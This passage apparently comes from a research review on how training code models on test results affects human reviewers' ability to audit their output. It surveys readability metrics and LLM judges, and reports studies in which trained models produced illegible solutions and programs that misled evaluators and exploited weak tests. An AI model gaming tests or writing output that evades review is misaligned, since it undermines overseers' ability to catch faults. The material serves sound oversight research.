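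Even single-letter variable names do not always make code harder to work with. *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), from the software engineering research digest It Will Never Work in Theory, describes experiments in which changing the variable names in a function made no significant difference to how well people could modify it. A survey in the same research found that programmers strongly associate certain letters with certain types and meanings, so a reader may learn as much from a loop counter called `i` as from one with a longer name.

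Bad variable names could partly explain why experiments don't always find that names help programmers understand code. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017), nine professional developers read six methods from production code, with either the original names or single letters. In three of the methods, the original names gave no significant advantage because they were poor or even misleading. In general, the names of a function's inputs mattered more than those of variables inside it. Nine people are too few for a precise estimate, but the explanation is plausible, because a reader who trusts a misleading name could reach the wrong conclusion, while one who sees only `a` has to look at the code to find out what it means.

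These results suggest that if training shifts a model from names like `weight_kg` towards names like `w`, reviewers will probably lose some time, especially where the surrounding code doesn't show what the letter stands for. Longer names would make the model's code easier to audit only if they were accurate.

### Confusing constructs

Some code confuses readers no matter what names it uses. In an experiment, Gopstein and colleagues compared very small confusing fragments, which they called "atoms of confusion", with plainer code that does the same thing. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues note that the experiment linked several of these patterns to a higher rate of misunderstanding.

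The tangled courier function contains two similar fragments. The expression `4 * a` multiplies a price step by a truth value, which works because Python counts `True` as 1 and `False` as 0. The expression `a and w // 10` produces `False` for light parcels and a number for heavier ones. A reader who knows these rules can work out the price with some time and effort, but one who half remembers them may get it wrong without noticing, and a reviewer who makes that mistake can approve faulty code.

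Larger features, such as nesting and indentation, are harder to test one at a time. Rewriting nested conditions as a flat list often also changes the function's length and the order of its conditions. If people then read it faster, any of these changes could be the reason. Of the 95 mapped studies, nine examined control structures such as loops and conditions, and eight examined visual features such as indentation or syntax colouring.

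### Comments and model-written assertions

Comments can explain hard code in plain language. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how much comments help people read assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that reviewers could check a few assertions about a function's result instead of reading the whole function, but this would work only if reviewers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

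The experiment had 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short Python functions, each with a description and a correct implementation, and judged whether an assertion about the function's result was correct. OpenAI language models wrote the assertions, and half were correct. An incorrect assertion would raise an error for at least one correct result.

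Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. These rates average about 61%, compared with 50% for someone who accepted every assertion. Participants were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5, and those with more programming experience did not do detectably better.

The worst case was a function that returns the sorted values two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion built the expected answer from the first list but kept the repeats. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion compares this with `[1, 1]` and stops the program. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, although 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

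Participants who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who wrongly accepted one. More time might help reviewers catch errors, but participants could also have spent the extra time after noticing the error. When ten other programmers solved similar tasks while thinking aloud, they often worked through a failing example only to confirm an error they already suspected.

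To test the effect of comments, Kaufman and Murali showed participants some assertions with no comment and others with a comment that was exact, too strict, too loose or wrong. Exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. With loose comments, which left out part of what the assertion required, participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, significantly fewer than with exact comments. They judged 62.7% correctly with no comment, though the difference between loose comments and no comment could be due to chance. Loose comments raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

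An older experiment by Börstler and Paech, which Kaufman and Murali cite, found that comments about the purpose of code made it more readable but did not necessarily help people understand it. Raters who prefer commented code because it feels clearer could teach a model to add comments that do not help people find faults.

Comparing each part of an assertion with the matching part of the function's description seemed to help programmers in the thinking-aloud sessions. They often did this, and they did better on assertions that allowed it. A reader can check the plain courier function against the price list in the same way. When programmers relied on a general feeling that an assertion was right or wrong, they were mistaken in 7 of 12 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers chose the five functions for the sessions because those functions had produced extreme results.

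The form of an assertion also seemed to matter. Participants did better on assertions that checked a value's type or required two quantities to be equal, and somewhat worse on "if this holds, then that must hold" assertions. Incorrect assertions had a slightly higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through code, but this did not explain why people missed the errors. These comparisons were exploratory, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

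Models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation wrote the assertions and comments. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot. The experiment also had no assertions written by people, so it cannot show that model-written ones are unusually hard to judge.

### Hard text and missing authorship

People can struggle with model-written code because the text is hard to follow, or because they lack what an author learns while writing, such as why a condition is there and which alternatives failed. Training on test results can make the text harder or easier to follow, but the reviewer still didn't write it, so only the first cause bears on whether such training harms legibility. Researchers could measure that harm by giving people unfamiliar programs that the same model wrote before and after training.

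The experiments on names and confusing constructs isolate the effect of hard-to-read text, because the participants had not written any of the versions. Kaufman and Murali's comparison of comments isolates it in the same way. Participants brought their own code to only one of the 95 mapped studies.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied authorship more directly. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, calculate grades and calculate an invoice. Both methods that a participant produced had to pass a test suite. The participants did not know that a test of their understanding would follow.

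The experimenter then planted faults in the code, for example by adding one to a number, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. Each method the participants had produced contained four faults, and the one they had never seen contained five. Participants searched for the faults without running the code.

| | Self-written | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
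| Average time spent on the method | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found faults that participants attributed to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not given |
| Marked places that contained no planted fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimated times per fault are adjusted for differences in skill, task and order. Participants needed about 22% less time per fault in self-written code than in chatbot code, though the plausible range is wide, from about 1% to 38%. The gap between chatbot code and unseen code was much larger. The measure is misleading when a participant found no faults, because the researchers then used the whole time spent as the time per fault. Someone who found nothing and gave up after a minute would seem faster than someone who found two faults in three minutes.

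The comparison between chatbot code and unseen code mostly measures the effect of familiarity. For two of the three tasks, a language model had also written the unseen solution. But with the chatbot code, participants had already worked on the problem, written prompts and fitted the answer into a program, and that experience roughly halved their time per fault. The slower search through unseen code is therefore not evidence that models write code that is hard to read.

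The comparison between self-written and chatbot code cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of having written it, because both changed together. Memory seems to account for much of the difference. Multiplying the shares in the table suggests that, out of every 100 planted faults in self-written code, participants found about 52 from memory and 36 in other ways, compared with about 27 and 53 in chatbot code. Participants could clearly find faults in the chatbot code by reading it, but the figures cannot show how readable each text was, because someone who remembers a line doesn't need to work out what it does.

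Eight participants blamed the generated code itself, saying that it differed from what they expected, for instance because it used functions they didn't know or was too complex and detailed. Such impressions can be wrong. One participant argued that human-written code is usually easier to follow and gave the unseen method as an example, but a language model had written that method too.

Participants who kept more of the chatbot's code took longer to find each fault, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. This fits the idea that people learn about a program by working on it. It could also be that participants who were less engaged overall copied more and searched less carefully. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

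Participants took almost 25 minutes on average to write a method alone and about 14 and a half with the chatbot. The ten minutes saved were much more than the extra half-minute they spent finding faults in chatbot code, but they also missed more faults in it. The methods were tiny, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with program size.

Other studies of this kind have found different effects on how much understanding people lose. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. Another experiment, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with and without AI. The tools also changed how much of the work people did themselves,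 so neither comparison isolates the effect of hard-to-read text.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled trial by Borg and colleagues, tested whether using an AI assistant to write code affects how easily other developers can change it. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, other developers changed the resulting code without AI help. None of them had written the code they received, so any difference between the two groups had to come from the code itself. The trial had 151 participants across both phases, most of them professionals, and found no significant overall difference in how long the second-phase changes took.

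This is some evidence that AI help does not generally make code harder to work with. But the first-phase developers could edit the assistant's output and may have removed its worst parts. The second-phase developers were also adding a feature rather than auditing the code, and someone can do that quickly while overlooking an existing fault. Equal speed therefore does not rule out a difference in how many faults a reviewer would miss.

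## Which measures of readability are valid

Experiments with programmers are too slow for comparing thousands of programs, so researchers usually score readability automatically. They use a static analyzer, which inspects code without running it, or ask a language model to rate the code. For audits, a score is valid if readers miss more faults in the code that scores worse. Validation studies rarely test this directly and mostly compare scores with people's ratings, reading times or answers to questions about the code.

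### Four scores on the courier function

In 1976, Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through code. For a single function, it equals the number of decision points plus one. The plain courier function has two `if` statements, so it scores 3. The tangled version has no `if`, but its `and` is a decision point because Python skips the second half of `a and w // 10` when `a` is false, so it scores 2.

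The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes its rules. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop, a condition or a run of logical operators, adds one point, and each level of nesting adds another. For example, an `if` inside a loop adds 2, and a further `if` inside that adds 3.

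The Maintainability Index combines cyclomatic complexity with the number of lines and a quantity called Halstead volume. If a program contains $N$ operators and operands in total, $\eta$ of them distinct, its volume is $V = N \log_2 \eta$. With cyclomatic complexity $G$ and $L$ lines, a common version of the index is

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{100}{171}\,\bigl(171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2 \ln L\bigr)$$

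and higher is better. Counting only arithmetic, comparison and logical signs as operators, the plain function has a volume of 13.9 and the tangled one 72.3, but their index values are almost equal, at 74.6 and 73.6. Tools differ in what they count. Including `if`, `return` and `=` reverses the order, to 70.9 for the plain function and 72.7 for the tangled one.

An analyzer's warning count depends on which rules its users switch on. A rule against names shorter than three letters would produce three warnings, all for the tangled version, while a rule that allows only one `return` per function would produce two, both for the plain version. Tools that look for the same kind of problem can also disagree. Kadam cites a comparison in which the security analyzer Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of model-written programs, while another, CodeQL, flagged 9% to 17% of the same programs.

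Researchers often report warnings per thousand lines. A tangled four-line function with three warnings has a rate of 750, and adding four harmless lines would halve that rate without removing any problem.

This table also includes the version of the function with unnecessary checks for missing weights.

| Score | Plain | Tangled | With extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 2 | 5 |
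| Cognitive complexity | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Maintainability Index | 74.6 | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| Short-name warnings per 1,000 lines | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Extra-`return` warnings per 1,000 lines | 333 | 0 | 333 |

Both complexity scores rate the tangled version as simplest because they don't count the arithmetic it uses for branching. The version with extra checks is tedious but easy to follow line by line, yet it does worst on both complexity scores and on the index. The index depends heavily on length. Going from 4 lines to 12 lowers it by 17.8 of its 171 points, while the fivefold difference in volume between the plain and tangled versions accounts for only 8.6 points.

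### How the scores compare with measured understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of such scores, using the 440 judgements of Java methods that De Silva and colleagues later reused. According to Wyrich and colleagues, none of the 121 metrics correlated significantly with measured understanding. The metrics included code length, cyclomatic complexity, and measures of documentation and developer experience.

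The text of the code may still affect how well people understand it, despite this result. Only eight or nine people read each method and answered three questions about it, so the measure of how well people understood a method rests on at most 27 answers from people with different skills. That much noise can hide a modest relationship. Muñoz Barón and colleagues note that a larger sample did not change the result, but they also note that Trockman and colleagues found a small, significant correlation when they reanalysed the data with combinations of metrics.

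A metric may predict performance on one task but not another. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of exam answers from an introductory Java course, in which cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were related to how well students traced a program's output, but not to how well they explained its purpose. An auditor has to do both, because finding a fault means comparing what the code does with what it is meant to do.

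Cognitive complexity has better support. Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined data from ten studies, with about 24,000 measurements of people's understanding of 427 code snippets. Cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they rated it. Results were mixed for the correctness of their answers, which matters most in an audit. Part of the correlation with time may come from length, because longer functions usually contain more branches and take longer to read.

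SonarSource's early evidence for the metric was that developers acted on it. Across 22 open-source projects, the company counted a team as accepting the metric if the team fixed the code that the tool flagged, and reported 77% acceptance. But the earlier experiment by Wyrich and colleagues with made-up difficulty values showed that a displayed score can change how people rate code without measurably changing how well they understand it. Every method in that experiment had a real cognitive complexity of 19, above the threshold of 15 at which SonarSource suggests rewriting code. Raters who can see a tool's score will tend to agree with it whether or not it is valid, so a validation study has to hide the score.

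Comparing two pieces of code may be easier than scoring each one alone. De Silva and colleagues used 150 Java snippets to train models to predict either how well people understood a single snippet or how readable they found it, and also to predict which of two snippets was easier or whether they were about the same.

They compared each model with simple baselines, such as always giving the most common answer. This check matters because people understood so few of the methods. If understanding a method means answering all three questions correctly, the averaged results class 48 of the 50 methods from Scalabrino's experiment as "not understood", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 96% of the time.

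Models that scored single snippets rarely beat the baselines, and their average improvement never exceeded 33.4%. Models that compared snippets beat the baselines in 96.8% of configurations, by up to 159.8%. The improvements are relative to the baseline, so raising a performance score from 0.3 to 0.6 would count as 100%. Predictions of individual developers' judgements were less consistent than predictions of the average judgement.

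Comparison is a good way to study how training changes code, because researchers can pair programs that a model wrote for the same task before and after training. But 12,100 of the 12,540 human measurements in the data were students' readability ratings of short snippets, so the results are better evidence of which snippet people prefer than of where they would miss a fault.

### What fails on model-written code

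Complexity scores are hard to interpret when training also changes the length of the code. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics added little information once the researchers controlled for size. A rise in total cyclomatic complexity after training could mean that the model writes more tangled logic or just more code. Kadam also describes an evaluation in which the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions, so the conclusion could depend on which score was used.

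Researchers have also trained readability models, which predict human ratings from features such as line length, nesting and vocabulary. Most were trained on ratings of human-written code. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) compared several models' scores with developers' ratings of 120 AI-generated Java methods. Scores from Scalabrino and colleagues' model correlated moderately with the ratings, but agreement was fairly low overall.

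*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) describes a very compact program that finds the day of the week using month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it 1 out of 5, but four established readability models scored it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of their benchmark predictions.

Wang and Barr also tested the scorers on 13 kinds of edit that should reduce readability, such as removing comments, inserting unrelated code and replacing names with shorter or misleading ones. They applied each kind separately to 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects, then checked how often each scorer scored the edited version lower. The table shows some of the results. The first three scorers are older models named after their first authors, and BTTF is Wang and Barr's own model.

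| Scorer | All edits, Java | All edits, Python | Name edits, Java | Name edits, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett | 33.5% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 44.3% |
| Scalabrino | 61.4% | not available | 23.7% | not available |
| Dorn | 79.8% | 68.4% | 55.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| BTTF | 93.8% | 87.6% | 90.8% | 80.5% |

If training led a model to use variable names like `w` instead of `weight_kg`, the score from Scalabrino's readability model would probably not fall, and might even rise. Recent language models are much better at detecting such edits, but the edits are crude, and a judge that can tell a garbled class from the original may still be unable to rank two ordinary programs by readability.

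BTTF combines 11 features, five of which measure how surprising parts of the code are to a language model. A token's surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Across six sets of human ratings, BTTF's predictions had an average rank correlation of about 0.63 with the ratings, compared with 0.54 for the best alternative. Wang and Barr chose the features using all six sets, so the 0.63 may be somewhat optimistic.

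In a study of training, BTTF's surprisal features could make a language model's programs look readable even if people struggled with them, because a model tends to write code that similar models can easily predict.

### Language models as judges

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models as readability judges. Its benchmark, CoReEval, contains 656 snippets with human ratings, and the models scored each snippet from 0 to 20 under many prompts and settings. The correlation between model and human scores was 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and zero in CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Scalabrino's readability model did slightly better in Java, at 0.31.

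The judges were also lenient. They rated 65.0% of all snippets as readable, compared with 43.7% for people. The gap was widest in CUDA, where the judges rated 49.4% as readable and people 16.2%. Leniency alone would do little harm when comparing two models, because it would raise both scores. The weak correlations are more serious, because they mean that the judges often ranked snippets differently from people.

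Kadam cites evidence that judges also favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. In another experiment that Kadam cites, every judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments, even when it had first written tests. Such edits shouldn't affect a score for correctness, but a new name should often affect a score for readability. A change in the readability score after a comment is added is harder to interpret, since the comment may not help anyone understand the code.

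Kadam's own re-evaluation, from October 2026, gave much better results. Kadam rated the readability and maintainability of 440 model-written outputs from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described each level. Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge, with a correction for its tendency to favour length. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). A second rater, who did not know the other scores or which model had written the code, rated 383 of the outputs. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of the two people's ratings. GPT-6.1 Sol, a judge from another company, had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings.

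Better models explain part of the difference from CoReEval. Six of CoReEval's ten judges had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the others included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Wang and Barr gave CoReEval's best simple prompt to GPT-6.1 Sol and averaged three scores per snippet. The rank correlation was 0.52 on the set that supplied all of CoReEval's Python and CUDA code and some Java. Because the set mixes three languages, some of that correlation may arise because both people and the model rate CUDA as harder to read than Python.

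Yet on Buse and Weimer's older set of short Java snippets, the same judge reached only 0.21, while Posnett's much simpler model reached 0.75. Human raters gave one three-statement snippet, which included a 116-character line, an average of 2.6 out of 5. GPT-6.1 Sol identified several of its problems, including an unclear name, unexplained arguments and a long final line, but gave them too little weight and scored the snippet 18 out of 20.

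How much the code varies in readability probably matters as well. Kadam's outputs came from four models of very different ability, using several techniques for improving code, so some were presumably much cleaner than others, and large differences are easier to rank. In CoReEval's Python set, people rated only 1.7% of the snippets as unreadable, which left fewer clear differences for a judge to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, because people rated 30.8% of the CUDA snippets as unreadable and the correlation there was still zero.

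The human ratings in the older sets may also be less reliable. In one set that CoReEval uses, nine people rated each snippet from 1 to 5. Their ratings of the same snippet typically had a standard deviation of about 0.9, according to *Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering* (2024). *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* reports that up to a third of the evaluations in available readability data contradict themselves. A judge cannot agree closely with ratings that are partly noise. Kadam's raters used a written rubric that defined each score, which probably reduced this noise.

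Kadam and the second rater had a rank correlation of only 0.66 with each other, so some noise remained in their ratings. If each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with independent noise, even a judge that matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate with one rater at only about $\sqrt{0.66} \approx 0.81$. The judge's correlation with Kadam, 0.79, is close to that limit. Averaging the two raters should cancel some of the noise and raise the correlation, but the judge's correlation with the average was lower, at 0.72. The judge's ratings may therefore match some of Kadam's particular preferences, perhaps because both followed similar criteria, although the difference is small and the second rater scored fewer outputs.

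Three more engineers rated 114 of the outputs, and their ratings correlated at 0.67 with the judge's. They and the second rater all worked at Kadam's company, so developers elsewhere might agree less. No experiment has varied the judges, the code and the human ratings one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap between the two studies.

A current judge with a clear rubric can apparently reproduce some developers' opinions about as well as another developer could. That makes it a reasonable measure of readability, at least for code like that in the validation sample. It is not yet a measure of legibility, because both studies compared the judges only with ratings, and people's opinions of code can differ widely from their understanding of it. In the earlier experiment, people claimed to understand far more methods than they did.

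### An experiment that would measure legibility

Researchers could measure how training on test results affects legibility by asking people to audit programs that the same model wrote before and after the training. Both versions would get the same tasks. The researchers would keep only programs that pass the tests, since reviewers mostly see those.

For each program, researchers would prepare a correct copy and a copy with a planted fault that the tests miss, such as the wrong price for a parcel of exactly 10 kg. Programs for the same task should contain the same fault. Otherwise one model's code might seem more legible only because its faults were easier to spot. Planted faults may differ from those that models make themselves, so including some of the models' own faults, found with a larger test suite, would help.

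For each task, each reader would get the specification and one program, and would decide whether the program was correct. Readers shouldn't know which model wrote it, how any tool scored it or what share of the programs are faulty. They should also point to any fault they suspect, so that the researchers can tell real discoveries from lucky guesses.

When readers are asked to find faults in code, a time limit makes the results easier to interpret. Without one, careful readers might spend twice as long on tangled code and find just as many faults, so the loss of readability would appear only in their times. With a limit of five minutes per program, more of that loss should appear in the number of faults they find.

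Matching programs for size as well as task helps to separate the effect of tangled code from the effect of length. But if training makes programs longer, any effect of the extra length on audits is part of training's total effect, and matching for size would hide it. The researchers could analyse a size-matched set to learn whether the code is harder to check at a given length, and a set not matched for size to learn the total effect.

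The answers give two rates. Let $H$ be the share of faulty programs that readers flag and $F$ the share of correct programs that they flag by mistake. Psychologists combine such rates into a measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Readers who flag faulty and correct programs equally often have a $d'$ of zero.

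Suppose readers flag 70% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones before training. Then $d' = 0.524 + 0.842$, or about 1.37. If they flag 55% and 35% after training, $d'$ falls to about 0.51. The participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment with assertions had a $d'$ of about 0.62 by the same formula.

The share of faults that readers find is not enough by itself to measure readability. Readers who flag 80% of faulty programs and 30% of correct ones find more faults than readers who flag 70% and 20%, but both groups distinguish faulty programs from correct ones equally well ($d' = 1.37$). The first group is just more willing to flag programs. If training made code look strange, readers might flag more programs, whether faulty or correct, and a study that counted only the faults they found could mistake this for better readability.

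Such an experiment needs many judgements. With 100 faulty and 100 correct programs judged in each condition, the standard error of the difference in $d'$ would be about 0.26 if the judgements are independent. A fall from 1.37 to 0.51 would be easy to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.25, researchers would need about 900 judgements of faulty programs and 900 of correct ones in each condition. In practice they would need more, because judgements by the same reader or about the same program are correlated.

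The results could also show which automatic scores are useful. Researchers could compare programs of similar size and check whether cognitive complexity, warning counts or a judge's ratings predict which faults readers miss. A score that passed this test on new programs would let them estimate legibility for far more code than people could read.

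## Training experiments that measured a loss of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues ran a similar experiment on school mathematics instead of code. Their results are still the clearest evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its output harder for people to check. There is less evidence on code, and some of it is disputed.

### Solutions trained only for the right answer

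The experiment used a model from the GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included human-written proofs. For each word problem, the model wrote a solution that ended in a number, and a grader checked only whether that number matched the known answer. Kirchner and colleagues trained the model on these grades using PPO with a small KL penalty.

The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the final number was still right. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because solutions were reaching the maximum length.

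To measure the effect on readers, the researchers showed contractors solutions from the starting model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They had to judge whether the whole solution, not just the final number, was valid, and if time ran out, they had to guess. The researchers asked them to be lenient about language. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

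In one task, a reader has 45 seconds to check a solution for the combined weight of five animals and their container. The solution correctly reaches 260 pounds, but it adds the six weights in a long series of partial sums, copying out the remaining terms at each step. The reader must follow these sums as well as check each weight.

In the full campaign, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, some of them on solutions from a second model that the researchers had trained to make its work easy to check. No contractor worked for more than four hours, which limited practice and fatigue. The researchers excluded four contractors whose answers they could not distinguish from guesses.

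Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were less accurate with the trained model's solutions and took longer to reach a correct verdict. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader's check is most useful.

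Part of the loss probably comes from length alone. A contractor who can check one solution in 45 seconds may not get through three solutions to the same problem. With more time, contractors might have regained some of the lost accuracy. The problems may also have become harder, because the researchers used only those for which a model had produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong tend to be harder. Harder problems are unlikely to explain the whole fall in accuracy, given how garbled the late solutions were.

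The size of the loss also depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have kept an earlier, less accurate but more legible version of the model, though they knew of no principled way to choose one.

These results differ from the ideal case described earlier, in which a pass-or-fail reward leaves the mix of styles among correct outputs unchanged. One likely reason is that the model worked out its answers in the solutions themselves. Solving a problem twice may make the model more likely to reach the right number, so the reward can favour repetition. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their setup conflates the reasoning a model needs with the explanation a reader needs, and suggest separating the two.

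### Programs trained to pass the two easiest tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used programming problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. They first fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate reference solutions, then trained it with PPO. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the starting model passed.

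The researchers wanted to study learning from human ratings but had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used this reward as a stand-in for human approval. In a pilot study, people often judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Two easy tests could therefore imitate a typical rater. The results of these two tests correlated with human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Passing every test, the best available measure of correctness, correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

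Wen and colleagues deliberately chose the tests that caught the fewest faults, whereas developers who train on test results usually add tests to catch more. In the courier example, tests at 1 and 6 kg would accept a function that charged 9 euros for every parcel above 2 kg, however heavy. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model learns to satisfy a hurried reviewer, although it also resembles ordinary training with a very weak test suite.

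Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs that models had written before and after the training. The students had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and didn't know which model had written it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Faulty programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
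| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

The second row covers only problems that both models got wrong. The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors than before, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

After training, the faulty programs also had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one pair of faulty programs, the starting model had put the main logic in a function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model had used nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. Evaluators put more effort into testing the trained model's program, which passed all their tests but only 26.8% of the full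 APPS tests for the problem. The starting model's clearer program passed 58.3% of the full tests.

Wen and colleagues argue that less readable code led evaluators to rely on tests, which the model had learned to pass. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much readability mattered. Someone who relies on easy tests will accept a faulty program that passes them, however readable it is. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. To isolate the effect of readability, the researchers could have asked some evaluators to judge the programs without running them. The style measurements also cover only faulty programs, so they don't show whether correct ones became harder to read.

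### The same model trained on every test

In an appendix to the same study, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for passing all of a problem's tests, which is closer to ordinary training. People judged the resulting programs on 160 problems chosen at random from the original 250. This time the programs became correct more often, and the share of faulty programs that evaluators accepted rose much less than under the weak reward. Evaluators also became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

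This suggests that weak tests caused most of the harm in the main experiment, which is mildly reassuring about training on thorough test suites. But the study is small, and evaluators could again run the programs, so successful testing might have hidden a loss of readability. The appendix reports correctness, approval and errors, but not the number of helper functions or the code's complexity.

Both results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They argue that these bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. This doesn't refute the other experiments, but the study is now weak evidence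 for a loss of legibility. The same caution applies to the reassuring appendix, which comes from the same project.

### What automatic checks found

Other researchers have trained models on correctness alone and used tools instead of human readers to examine the programs. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied a reward that includes a static analyzer. For comparison, they trained three sizes of the same coding model on unit tests alone, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed.

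They then ran three kinds of check. A type checker searched solutions to 519 general programming tasks for maintainability problems, such as missing or inconsistent statements of what kind of value a function takes and returns. A security detector searched solutions to 164 other tasks for a range of known weaknesses. The third check searched solutions to 85 database tasks for SQL injection, a flaw that lets someone insert a database command through an ordinary input field.

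These results can be used to test the prediction that training leaves the mix of styles among passing programs unchanged. The figures below show what fraction of the programs that passed the tests also passed the check, before and after training. Each is the share of programs that passed both, divided by the share that passed the tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Passed type check | Passed general security check | Passed SQL injection check |
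|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.5% → 30.0% | 28.6% → 11.7% | 48.6% → 3.0% |
| 3 billion | 19.7% → 20.3% | 39.1% → 27.0% | 45.1% → 6.8% |
| 7 billion | 18.3% → 18.2% | 36.7% → 36.7% | 90.9% → 4.1% |

The type-check results for the two larger models fit the prediction almost perfectly, but the database results contradict it. Before training, 50 of the largest model's 55 passing database programs were free of the flaw, and after training, 3 of 74 were.

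A difference in pass rates on these tasks doesn't explain the collapse. Before training, 50 of the largest model's 75 safe programs passed their tests, compared with 5 of its 10 unsafe ones, so selecting for passing programs should, if anything, have made safe programs slightly more common. These samples are small, and pass rates on the training tasks may have differed. Drift could still produce a result like this.

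Neither kind of check measures legibility. The tangled courier function would be no easier to follow if its first line stated that `w` is a number. But audits are meant to catch flaws like SQL injection, which a careful reader can see even though the program passes its tests. Training on tests alone can therefore give reviewers many more faults to find, even if the code is no harder to read.

Some evidence also suggests that training narrows the range of programs a model writes. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) used JPlag, a tool for detecting copied code, to compare several programs that a model wrote for the same task. JPlag is fairly insensitive to renamed variables and layout changes, so it mostly detects similarities in how the programs work. Training for correctness alone often made models repeat the same implementations. The experiments covered three open models and fairly short contest programs.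 They support the prediction that variety shrinks, but don't show whether the implementations that models still write are the clear ones.

### Missing comments

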